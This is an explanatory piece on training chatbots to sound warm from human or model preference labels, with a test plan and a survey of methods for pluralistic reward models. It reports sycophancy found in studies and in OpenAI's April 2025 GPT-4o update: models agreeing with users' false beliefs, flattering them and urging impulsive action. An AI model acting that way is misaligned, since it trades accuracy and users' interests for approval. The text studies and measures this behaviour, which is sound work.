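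Some evidence suggests that rubrics change style more easily than substance. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a model on about four fifths of 402 requests, each with about seven expert-curated criteria, and testing it on the rest. The model's average score on the held-out requests rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some content criteria remained unmet. Replies also became a third shorter, so the model didn't meet more criteria simply by padding them. The researchers used the same held-out requests to choose which version of the model to keep, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would on new requests.

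### Character training

Developers can also write down how the chatbot should behave and let models produce the comparisons. This is character training. According to Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, leading AI companies use it but don't publish the full details, so the researchers built an open version:

1. They wrote a "constitution" for each of 11 personas, with about ten statements in the first person. The humorous persona, for instance, finds thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious topics. Other personas were loving, sarcastic, sycophantic and even malicious.
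2. A larger model read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The smaller model in training answered the same prompts without it. DPO then treated the in-character answer as preferred and the plain one as rejected.
3. The trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it further on these.

Training mostly changed the model's manner. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original model replied only that it couldn't help. The loving version also declined but gently suggested healthier approaches, and the casual version responded that it wasn't comfortable helping with "that kind of thing".

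No rater compares replies in this procedure. The in-character answer is always treated as the preferred one, as if t = 1 for every pair, even when it exaggerates the character. If the larger model gives the grant applicant too much sympathy, the smaller one learns to do the same. The procedure relies on the researchers' judgement rather than raters', because the researchers wrote the constitutions, tried them out and revised the wording when they didn't like the results.

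To measure the change, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. A judge model then guessed the trait from the reply. Training made three different models' preferences among about 150 traits much more similar, raising their average rank correlation from 0.44 to 0.87. The loving persona came out gentler and more contemplative, while one that told hard truths for humanity's benefit was less inclined to sycophancy. But the judge had also written the in-character answers, so the test mainly shows that the training instilled that model's idea of each trait, and doesn't show whether a person would find the loving persona loving.

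*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) adds a stage of reinforcement learning in which a judge model rewards replies for following a constitution. The researchers gave their models five rules, including to be honest, to avoid harm and to prefer certain cheeses. They included the cheeses because a new cheese preference is easy to detect, while a model that was already fairly honest would show less change. The same procedure can train a model to be kind or to like a particular cheese, and it doesn't check whether users want either.

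## Checking what the trained model learned besides warmth

A chatbot that becomes warmer in training may change in other ways too. The replies that raters find warmest may also be longer, sound more confident or agree more with the user, and the labels don't show which of these qualities the raters responded to.

### How raters can agree and still teach the wrong thing

Suppose the grant applicant adds that she thinks funders have to accept a late application if you apologise. One reply sympathises and tells her she is right. Another sympathises just as much but tells her that this isn't true under this funder's rules. Raters who haven't read the rules may well prefer the first reply because it seems kinder. If four out of five choose it, the developer gets a clear majority label, and the chatbot learns that agreeing with people is part of being warm. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning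 agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

Raters may share preferences besides warmth, such as the preference for longer replies that Broukhim and colleagues found. A rater in a hurry might take headings and bullet points as a sign of care, and one who can't check a medical answer might judge it by how sure it sounds.

Shared preferences are hard to spot because they raise agreement. Suppose each rater's score for a reply is the sum of three parts:

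score = Q + S + E

Q is the quality that the developer wants to measure, S is the effect of something else that all the raters like, such as length, and E is the individual rater's error. If the parts are independent and vary equally, the correlations are:

| Correlation between | No shared preference (S = 0) | Shared preference |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters' scores | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One rater's score and Q | 0.71 | 0.58 |
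| The average of five raters and Q | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| The average of 100 raters and Q | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The raters who share a preference agree with each other more, but their scores measure the quality less accurately, and even a very large panel of them can't exceed 0.71.

The worry that raters teach chatbots to agree with people goes back at least to Sharma and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*. Ibrahim and colleagues cite it among several papers showing that training on human preferences can make a model seem more helpful while making it less accurate. A Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 provides more recent evidence. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, the researchers gave personal dilemmas to 11 models, which sided with the person asking 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants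 preferred the flattering replies and came away more convinced that they were right. If raters share that preference, their labels will reflect it.

A developer can look for shared preferences in the labels before training on them. One way is to measure how the two replies in each comparison differ, then fit a regression:

ln(odds that raters prefer reply A) = b₁ × (difference in warmth) + b₂ × (difference in length) + b₃ × (difference in agreement with the user)

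The regression could include more terms, such as formatting and confidence. If b₃ is 0.4, raters choose the reply that agrees with the user about 60% of the time when everything else is equal. Training can amplify a small preference like this until the chatbot agrees with the user nearly every time. If almost every warm reply in the data also agrees with the user, the regression can't separate the effects of warmth and agreement, and the developer will have to write new replies that have one quality without the other.

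### Training five models to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026) directly tested whether making a chatbot warmer changes anything else. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply as if the user's closest and most supportive friend had written it. They told GPT-4o to show empathy and validate the user's feelings, among other things, but to leave the facts alone. They then compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals to check that the facts had not changed.

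They then trained five models from 2024 (Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o) to imitate the rewritten replies. To track warmth, they used a small language model to calculate how much more likely a text was after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". This score rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer than the original models' replies.

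The tests used questions with known answers on four subjects: trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Each set had 500 questions, except the conspiracy theory set, which had 125. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Two of the researchers also marked 235 answers by hand, and GPT-4o's marks matched one researcher's 90% of the time and the other's 86%. The marking was lenient, because GPT-4o's instructions were to accept an answer if any part of it was correct.

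The models also answered altered versions of each question. Some began with a remark about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the chatbot or how much depended on the answer. Some included a false belief, such as a user asking for the capital of France and adding that it is probably London. Altogether, each question had 18 versions, and the models gave almost 440,000 answers.

### How many more mistakes the warm models made

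The warm models made more mistakes on every subject. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that allowed for differences between models and subjects.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad. It shrank to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the chatbot or deferred to it. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

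When users stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. Sycophancy explains only part of this, because the warm models were also wrong more often than the original models when users stated no belief. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports gaps of 10.98 points with a false belief and 7.60 without one. Only the difference, 3.38 points, is evidence that warmth training made the models more likely to go along with the user.

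These figures are hard to square with the paper's abstract, which gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points. The average is below that range, and even the figures for sadness and false beliefs are near the bottom of it. The preprint's results for each model help to explain the discrepancy. This table shows how many points higher the warm version's error rate was:

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
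|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The gaps run from 0.3 to 27.5 points. Across all the versions of the questions, only about a third of the gaps are 10 points or more, and most of those belong to Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. So "10 to 30" describes the worse cases, and 7.43 is a better summary of what happened to an ordinary question. (The final paper's figures differ slightly from the preprint's.)

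The table also shows that the effect of sadness varied by model. On questions without a false belief, the gap widened for three of the models when the user was sad, but narrowed for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. A developer therefore can't assume that the average of 11.9 points will hold for any particular model.

The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, made the headline figure more confusing by announcing in its press release that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". That is a different claim from an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 27.4%, the increase is 7.4 percentage points, but the model makes 37% more mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues give the average relative increase as 60.3%. It is this high partly because the models originally made few mistakes on some subjects, so a small rise could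 double the number.

### Was warmth the cause?

Any extra training can damage a model, so a rise in errors after warmth training doesn't prove that warmth caused it. The best evidence that it did is a control experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained new copies of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These "cold" models did about as well as the originals or better, ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. They also made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

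This control is more convincing because, according to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, not by rewriting the originals. If the warm rewriting had introduced factual mistakes, most of them should have carried over to the cold replies, and the cold models should have performed worse too.

The researchers also ruled out some other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect of warmth training from 7.43 points to 6.99. (This also means that raters who like long replies aren't always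 wrong to.)

Refusals may have skewed the results. The researchers excluded them for every subject except conspiracy theories, and the original Llama-70B declined medical questions 633 times, compared with 50 for its warm version. If the original model declined mostly hard questions, its error rate would look lower than it should. But Mistral-Small, which had some of the largest gaps, declined more questions after warmth training than before, so refusals are unlikely to explain the overall result.

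The researchers acknowledge that their warm and cold styles may differ in more than warmth, so the cold control may not isolate the effect of warmth. The warm replies validated the user's feelings, as the instructions required, and a model that learns to write "that makes complete sense" about a feeling may start to write it about a claim. Training for sympathy without validation might have done less harm.

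Results from simply asking models to be warm suggest that the loss of accuracy does vary. The researchers gave three of the original models a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation) telling them to be warm. In the preprint, Qwen-32B became less accurate under every condition, by 1.6 to 11.8 points. Llama-70B became 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions but 3.7 points less accurate when a sad user stated a false belief.

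### What the experiment says about raters

GPT-4o wrote the warm replies that the models learned to imitate, and no rater chose between replies during this training. The experiment therefore shows that these ways of making a model warmer have a drawback, but not whether training on what raters agree about has that drawback or any other.

Ibrahim and colleagues mention raters only as one possible explanation for the result. Raters who judged replies during the models' earlier training may have rewarded warmth over correctness, so that the models already associated warmth with less correct replies when the researchers began. Or the models may have picked up this association from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because all five models had learned from both human writing and earlier rounds of training.

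If raters cause the problem, a developer could fix it with better instructions or fact-checked labels. If human writing causes it, even perfect labels for warmth might bring some inaccuracy with them, and the developer would have to train for accuracy at the same time. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly, such as skilled therapists. They leave open whether either would work.

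The numbers also may not apply to current chatbots. The models are old by 2026 standards, and large companies may use training methods that protect accuracy better. Real users may rarely combine a personal disclosure with a factual question and a mistaken guess. But people use companion apps for much more emotional conversations than the ones in this training data, and the researchers expect many developers of these apps to keep using simple methods like theirs.

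### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is closer to that of a developer training on people's approval. The company finished releasing an update to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

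OpenAI first explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April. It had been trying to improve the model's default personality, partly by using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company said it had focused too much on this kind of short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The model had drifted towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

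On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which described a more complicated cause. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One of them added the thumbs data as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change had contributed.

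The same account explains why OpenAI released the update anyway:

- Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the new model.
- Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model said that it felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

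OpenAI had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' unease, and went with the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up comes from the person who received the reply, not from a paid rater, and since usually only one person receives each reply, developers can't calculate agreement. So the episode doesn't show that high rater agreement produces sycophancy. The A/B test is more relevant because users as a group liked the new model while a few testers had doubts. A developer who counted the testers as five more votes would also have overruled them. The testers' judgement was useful because they looked at the model's behaviour across many conversations, whereas each user reacted to a reply that pleased them.

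OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it started a full withdrawal, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to change how it approves releases. Problems with a model's personality can now block a release even when the A/B tests look good, and the approval process includes sycophancy tests. The company planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback.

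### How OpenAI has adjusted warmth since

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's tone many times since then, and not always in the same direction. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was over two thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. But users complained that it was cold, and within weeks OpenAI made it warmer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the model would say "good question" and "great start" more often, and OpenAI found no increase in flattery in its internal tests.

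That reassurance is only partial, because a model can avoid flattering people and still confirm a sad user's false belief. A test for flattery would therefore have missed most of the mistakes in Ibrahim's experiment.

OpenAI continued in this direction in November 2025, when its *GPT-5.1* introduced a version of its most-used model as "now warmer". Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists new styles users could choose, including "Friendly", "Efficient" and "Candid", and notes that users had rebelled against earlier personality changes. Tech Digest's *OpenAI introduces user controls for ChatGPT tone and enthusiasm* describes the settings OpenAI added a month later for more or less warmth and enthusiasm.

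OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several smaller changes in 2026. In January, GPT-5.2 Instant became more conversational, and less than three weeks later its tone became "more measured and grounded". OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. In March, it reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, remarking that problems of tone don't always show up in benchmarks. A second update that month cut down on teasing phrases like "You'll never believe…". According to a later edition of the *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified in August how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. It did so in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave.

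The most recent change came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI updated GPT-6 to give shorter answers with less excessive flattery, according to Tom's Guide. This should mean fewer replies that open by praising the question, and it is nearly the opposite of the company's August 2025 change. The update applies to people who use ChatGPT for free, without logging in or on the cheap Go plan. The main model for other paying subscribers stays the same. Two weeks earlier, Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it concealed features that make ChatGPT extraordinarily accommodating in order to keep people using it.

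Some evidence suggests that newer models are safer in this respect. Digital Trends cites a study by researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and work by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce that found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. But each new model differs from the last in many ways, so these comparisons can't show how a given change in warmth affected accuracy. Testing that would require two versions of one model that differ only in how they were trained to sound.

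### A test plan

A developer who trains a chatbot on warmth ratings can borrow most of Ibrahim and colleagues' design and add the raters that it lacks.

1. Rate warmth and accuracy separately. Raters should judge how warm a reply is, and other people should check its facts against a known answer. If the same person does both, a friendly reply may seem more accurate than it is. The developer should also report two results, because a single combined score could rise while accuracy falls.

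2. Test the raters on replies with equal content. For each of a few hundred factual questions, the developer writes four replies of similar length and format: plain and correct, warm and correct, plain and wrong, warm and wrong. Someone has to check the warm versions carefully, since rewriting a reply can change its facts. Then raters compare the replies in pairs without seeing the answers.

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer a warm correct reply to a plain correct one, and 70% prefer the plain correct reply to a plain wrong one. In Bradley-Terry scores, warmth adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points and correctness adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the two effects are additive, a warm wrong reply scores 0.54 points higher than the plain correct one, and 63% of raters will choose it. The developer should test that pair directly, because a reward model trained on such labels would learn to score warm wrong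 replies above plain correct ones.

3. Include sad users with false beliefs. Each test question needs four versions: plain, with a sad remark, with a false belief, and with both. The applicant's version with both might say that she has had a terrible week and is sure that an apology will get her application accepted. All four are necessary to find out what causes the errors. For Qwen-32B, sadness alone widened the gap by 11.2 points and a false belief alone by 3.5, but the two together widened it by 17.9, which is more than their sum.

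To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 20% to 27%, a developer needs about 570 answers from each model. Detecting a difference of 3.4 percentage points between two such rises, roughly the size of the sycophancy effect in the preprint, takes about 5,000 answers per model in each condition. A developer needs fewer answers if every model gets the same questions.

4. Train a cold control. For a model that imitates rewritten replies, this means a copy trained on plain rewrites with the same settings. For a model trained on raters' choices, the developer can reverse the labels, so that the less warm reply in each pair counts as the better one. Both replies should be civil, or the control will learn to be rude. If the warm model makes more mistakes than the original and the cold one doesn't, warmth is the likely cause. If both get worse, the training itself is probably at fault.

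5. Vary the agreement. The developer can train one copy on pairs where raters were unanimous about which reply was warmer and another on the same number of pairs where they were split. If the copy trained on unanimous pairs is more sycophantic, raters may share a liking for being agreed with. The unanimous pairs will probably also differ more in warmth, so the developer should compare copies that are about equally warm after training.

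6. Decide in advance how much accuracy to give up. A company might accept one more error in 100 trivia answers and none in medical advice. It should also decide beforehand what happens if the numbers look good and experienced testers still think that something is wrong, since that is the situation OpenAI faced in April 2025.

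## Training for groups and individuals who want different tones

A chatbot can pass all these tests and still have the wrong tone for many of its users. If 27 people in 100 always dislike comfort from a machine, the gentle reply to the grant applicant will keep annoying them, even if it is accurate. Cleaner labels won't help, because the raters' disagreement comes from lasting differences in what they want, not from mistakes. The developer can look for one tone that suits everyone reasonably well, or give different people different tones.

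### Three versions of a travel assistant

*Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025), an experiment from the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, tested how much personality people want from a chatbot. The researchers asked 150 American adults to plan a day in New York with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Each person used one of three versions for up to ten minutes. Each version's prompt set five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) to the same level, either low, medium or high.

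| Rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (out of 5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Human-likeness (out of 5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Likeability (out of 5, medians) | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.30 |
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Intention to use it (out of 7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |

The medium version did best on all six ratings. It beat the low version significantly on all of them, but beat the high version significantly only on intelligence and likeability. The paper's abstract states that the medium version significantly outperformed both extremes, which is true only of those two ratings.

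The low version is also a poor stand-in for a brisk reply, because its prompt made it low in conscientiousness and emotional stability as well as friendliness. Someone who wants a businesslike assistant presumably doesn't want a careless, anxious one. Participants disagreed about the high version. One found it "exhausting" and compared it to a teenage cheerleader, while another thought it was great.

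Rahman and Desai also tested whether people prefer a chatbot with traits like their own. They measured participants' traits on scales from 1 to 5 and calculated:

match = 1 − (distance between the person's traits and the chatbot's) / √80

The distance is the square root of the sum of the five squared differences, with a maximum of √80. People with a closer match gave higher ratings on all six measures, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.30.

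These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the match depends heavily on which version a person used. Someone with the sample's average traits would have a match of 0.80 with the medium version, 0.62 with the high one and 0.34 with the low one. If people liked the medium version for any reason, their ratings would correlate with the match. When Rahman and Desai controlled for the version, the match explained a further 2.5% of the variation in trust, which was barely significant. It did not explain significantly more of the variation in ratings of intelligence, enjoyment, likeability or intention to use the assistant.

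The experiment therefore gives a developer some reason to choose a moderate default for practical tasks. It provides little evidence about lasting differences in taste, because each participant tried only one version, on a single day.

### The vote hidden in pooled comparisons

A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons is using a voting rule, probably without meaning to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the model can't see, such as who the rater is. It shows that Bradley-Terry training on such data implicitly applies the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

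To see why, suppose that raters compare every pair of replies equally often and that the model can give each reply any score.

1. The slope of the loss for one comparison is the predicted share minus the actual share. Training settles when these slopes add up to zero for every reply, so a reply's predicted shares have the same total as its actual shares.
2. If we also count each reply as tying with itself, the predicted total for a reply with score r is the sum of σ(r − r_b) over all replies b. This is the same function for every reply, and it rises with r.
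3. A reply that wins more comparisons in total must therefore have a higher score.

The rule counts wins and takes no account of how much anyone minds losing. Suppose the grant applicant could get a very warm reply, a moderately warm one or a brisk one. A majority of 60% mildly likes warmth, and a minority of 40% can't stand too much of it. The first two columns of numbers show how much each group would like each reply, out of 10:

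| Reply | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average liking | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very warm | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 60% |
| Moderately warm | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 50% |
| Brisk | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 40% |

The reward model gives its highest score to the very warm reply, which people like least on average. The majority would lose half a point by moving to the moderately warm reply, and the minority would gain four and a half. A rater who clicks on the better of two replies can't show how strongly they prefer it. Asking whether a reply is "slightly" or "much" better would recover some of that information, if raters use those words in roughly the same way.

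The Borda count also depends on which other replies the developer included. Suppose the developer drops the moderately warm reply and adds two clumsy brisk ones, which everyone likes less than the good brisk reply. The majority still likes the very warm reply best and the minority still likes it least, so it wins 60% of its comparisons, as before. The good brisk reply wins 40% of its comparisons against the very warm one and 100% against each clumsy one, for an average of 80%. It now gets the highest score, even though nobody has changed their mind about the two original replies.

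Many datasets have only two replies per prompt, and then the Borda count is simply a majority vote. The minority's strong dislike still disappears.

### Predicting a spread of scores

One response is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. In the simplest version, the model predicts a mean, r, and a spread, s:

P(rater prefers A to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

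Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which, like σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A Bradley-Terry model can represent a 60:40 split only as a small gap between two scores, while the new model can also represent it as a large gap if people differ widely on the two replies.

This flexibility causes a problem. A gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 predicts a 60:40 split, and so does a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Comparisons alone can't show which is right. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each reply, which record whether it clears a low bar, τ₁, and a high bar, τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the chances of clearing the two bars, then:

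s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂), and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

With bars at −1 and 1, a reply that clears the lower bar 84% of the time and the higher bar 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A reply that clears them 69% and 31% of the time has the same mean but a spread of 2. The second reply is as good as the first on average, but it divides people more.

Two other recent models don't assume that scores form a bell curve, which can't represent two camps of raters. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9. The chance that reply A beats reply B is the total probability of all the combinations in which A's score is higher. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the method behind many image generators, in which the model starts from a random number and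 removes noise in steps until it reaches a score. It does this 32 times for each reply, and the scores can cluster around several values.

| Model | Training data | Main baselines | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Four datasets with split votes, from about 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons | Bradley-Terry with soft or majority labels; mean and spread without the two bars | Accuracy, calibration and use in training |
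| Chen and colleagues | 130,000 examples from two public preference datasets | Bradley-Terry models and language models as judges | Accuracy and calibration |
| Wang, He and colleagues | 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 qualities; separately, 273,000 comparisons | A single-score model and one that predicts fixed quantiles | Accuracy, use in training and comparison with repeated human ratings |

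All three report better accuracy than their main baselines on average, though not everywhere. When Fang and colleagues trained a small model on MultiPref, adding the two bars raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% with ordinary soft labels to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But on a benchmark of real users' preferences, one of the new versions scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%. The labels for the two bars came from another reward model or a language model judge, not from people, so the predicted spread may partly reflect how much that model's scores vary among similar replies.

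Chen and colleagues say that their method can capture disagreement among annotators because it can give a reply a score distribution with two peaks. But their training pairs label one reply as chosen and the other as rejected, without recording how annotators split. Their analysis shows that training pushes the chosen reply's probability towards a score of 9 and the rejected reply's towards a score of 1.

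Even knowing what share of raters prefers each reply might not be enough to tell which reply is divisive. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. The model could give B a 5 and A either a 9 (60% of the time) or a 1 (40%). It could also give A a 5 and B either a 1 (60%) or a 9 (40%). Both sets of scores predict the vote perfectly, but A is the divisive reply in the first and B in the second. On role-play, the part of the evaluation closest to tone, the best version picked the better reply 72.1% of the time, a modest gain over 70.4% for Bradley-Terry.

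Wang, He and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about real disagreement among raters. They used replies from HelpSteer2 that several people had scored for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and measured how far the predicted scores would have to move, on average, to match the human ones. The distance was 0.80 points for their model and 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall spread of ratings for every reply, so the model had learned something about individual replies. For correctness ratings, the model beat the baseline on this measure but did slightly worse on two others.

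The model was worse at recognising which replies had divided raters. It predicted separate clusters of scores for 55.5% of replies whose helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart, but also for 37.6% of replies whose ratings were within a point of each other. About 43% of all the replies had divided raters. From these figures, we calculate that only about 53% of the replies with several predicted clusters had actually divided raters. HelpSteer2 has only a handful of ratings per reply, which give a rough picture of the true split, so some of these apparent errors may come from the data. None of the ratings concerned warmth.

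A developer can use the spread to avoid replies that some people hate. Fang and colleagues tried scoring replies near the bottom of their predicted range:

cautious score = r + Φ⁻¹(q) × s

With q = 0.2, the cautious score is the mean minus 0.84 times the spread. A very warm reply with a mean of 1 and a spread of 2 scores −0.68, while a moderately warm reply with a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.5 scores 0.18 and is chosen. Lower values of q led to better choices in the researchers' tests, though they measured quality with another reward model. In a similar test, Wang, He and colleagues subtracted 0.4 times the spread and improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points in every setting.

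A predicted spread of ratings also doesn't show which people prefer which tone. A developer can learn from it that people disagree about gentle replies, but not whether a particular grant applicant would like one.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed a method called jury learning in 2022 for questions on which people disagree, such as whether a comment is toxic. For tone, it would work like this:

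1. The developer trains a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a reply, using the text, the rater's identity and information about the rater's background.
2. The developer decides who should sit on a jury, for example 12 people, of whom four dislike comfort from chatbots.
3. A program draws raters who fit those seats and predicts each one's judgement.
4. The verdict is the median prediction. The program repeats the draw many times so that the result doesn't depend on one jury.

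Suppose eight of twelve jurors would rate the gentle reply 4 out of 5 for tone, and the other four would rate it 1. The median is 4. If the developer reserves seven of the twelve seats for people who dislike comfort, the median falls to 1, although no rater has changed their rating.

With a jury, the developer has to write down how seats are allocated, so other people can object if the allocation seems designed to get the answer the developer wants. An ordinary majority vote also allocates seats, usually according to who happened to sign up for rating work. A service for bereaved people could justify a different jury from the one used for a coding assistant.

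The jurors are only predictions, however. If a rater has judged few replies, the model relies mostly on other people with a similar background. A jury also still gives one verdict, so people who are outvoted get the wrong tone unless the developer chooses different juries for different users.

### Protecting the group that does worst

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proposed *MaxMin-RLHF* in 2024, a training objective that protects minorities. The developer sorts raters into groups with similar preferences and trains a reward model for each group. The developer then trains the chatbot to maximize the lowest average reward among the groups.

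In the example with three replies, the minority is the worse-off group under both the very warm reply, which it scores 0, and the moderately warm one, which it scores 4.5. Both groups give the brisk reply a 5, so the objective favours it. Pooled comparisons favour the very warm reply, and average liking favours the moderately warm one. The same preferences can therefore justify any of the three replies, depending on what the developer thinks it owes the minority.

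The objective requires comparing how well off two groups are, but Bradley-Terry scores don't allow this because each group's zero point is arbitrary. A developer could remove the arbitrary zero point by measuring each group's gain from the original chatbot, but the sizes of the gains would still be hard to compare. For example, the scores of the gentle reply and the alternative differ by 2.20 in a group that chooses the gentle reply 90% of the time, and by 0.41 in a group that chooses it 60% of the time. But members of the first group might all share a mild preference, while the second group might contain people who feel strongly on both sides.

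The choice of groups matters too. Protecting the worse-off of two large groups protects many people, but the worst-off of 50 small groups might be a few raters who misread the question, and the chatbot would adapt to them.

### Settings and automatic adaptation

If the developer doesn't need one tone for everyone, the simplest alternative is to let users choose, as ChatGPT does with its controls for style and warmth. A setting can work by adding text to the model's instructions, which requires no new ratings.

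Rahman and Desai show how much detail this may take. For each level of each trait, they wrote a description of the character and a list of directions for wording and punctuation. Five traits with three levels each give 243 combinations. They had GPT-4o fill in a personality questionnaire under every combination and compared its scores with the intended levels. The scores matched in 92.3% of 1,215 cases. The medium level, which participants liked best, was the hardest to produce. It accounted for all 93 misses, and about 23% of medium settings missed their target, by less than half a point on a five-point scale. A questionnaire is also an indirect test, because a model can describe itself as moderately friendly and still be too effusive with users.

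The researchers recommend starting at a medium setting and letting users correct the chatbot with feedback such as "too extraverted". This avoids long setup questions that many people would skip. But a fixed setting can't adapt to the situation. The grant applicant, for example, might want brisk answers about spreadsheets but some sympathy when she misses the deadline.

Automatic adaptation tries to learn such preferences from behaviour. In a method that Poddar, Wan and colleagues published in 2024, the system turns a user's past comparisons into a short list of numbers that represents her tastes. The reward model takes this list as input along with each reply, so the same reply can score high for one user and low for another. The system can adapt to a new user from some of her comparisons, without a new model. The reward model could also learn that she wants sympathy in some situations but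 not in others, if her comparisons cover both.

### Data that follow the same people

To learn individual tastes, a developer needs many judgements from each person, labelled so that they can be linked. Several people should judge some of the same replies, so that the developer can tell differences in taste from differences in topic. The replies also have to differ in tone, because a choice between two gushing replies can't show that someone prefers brisk ones.

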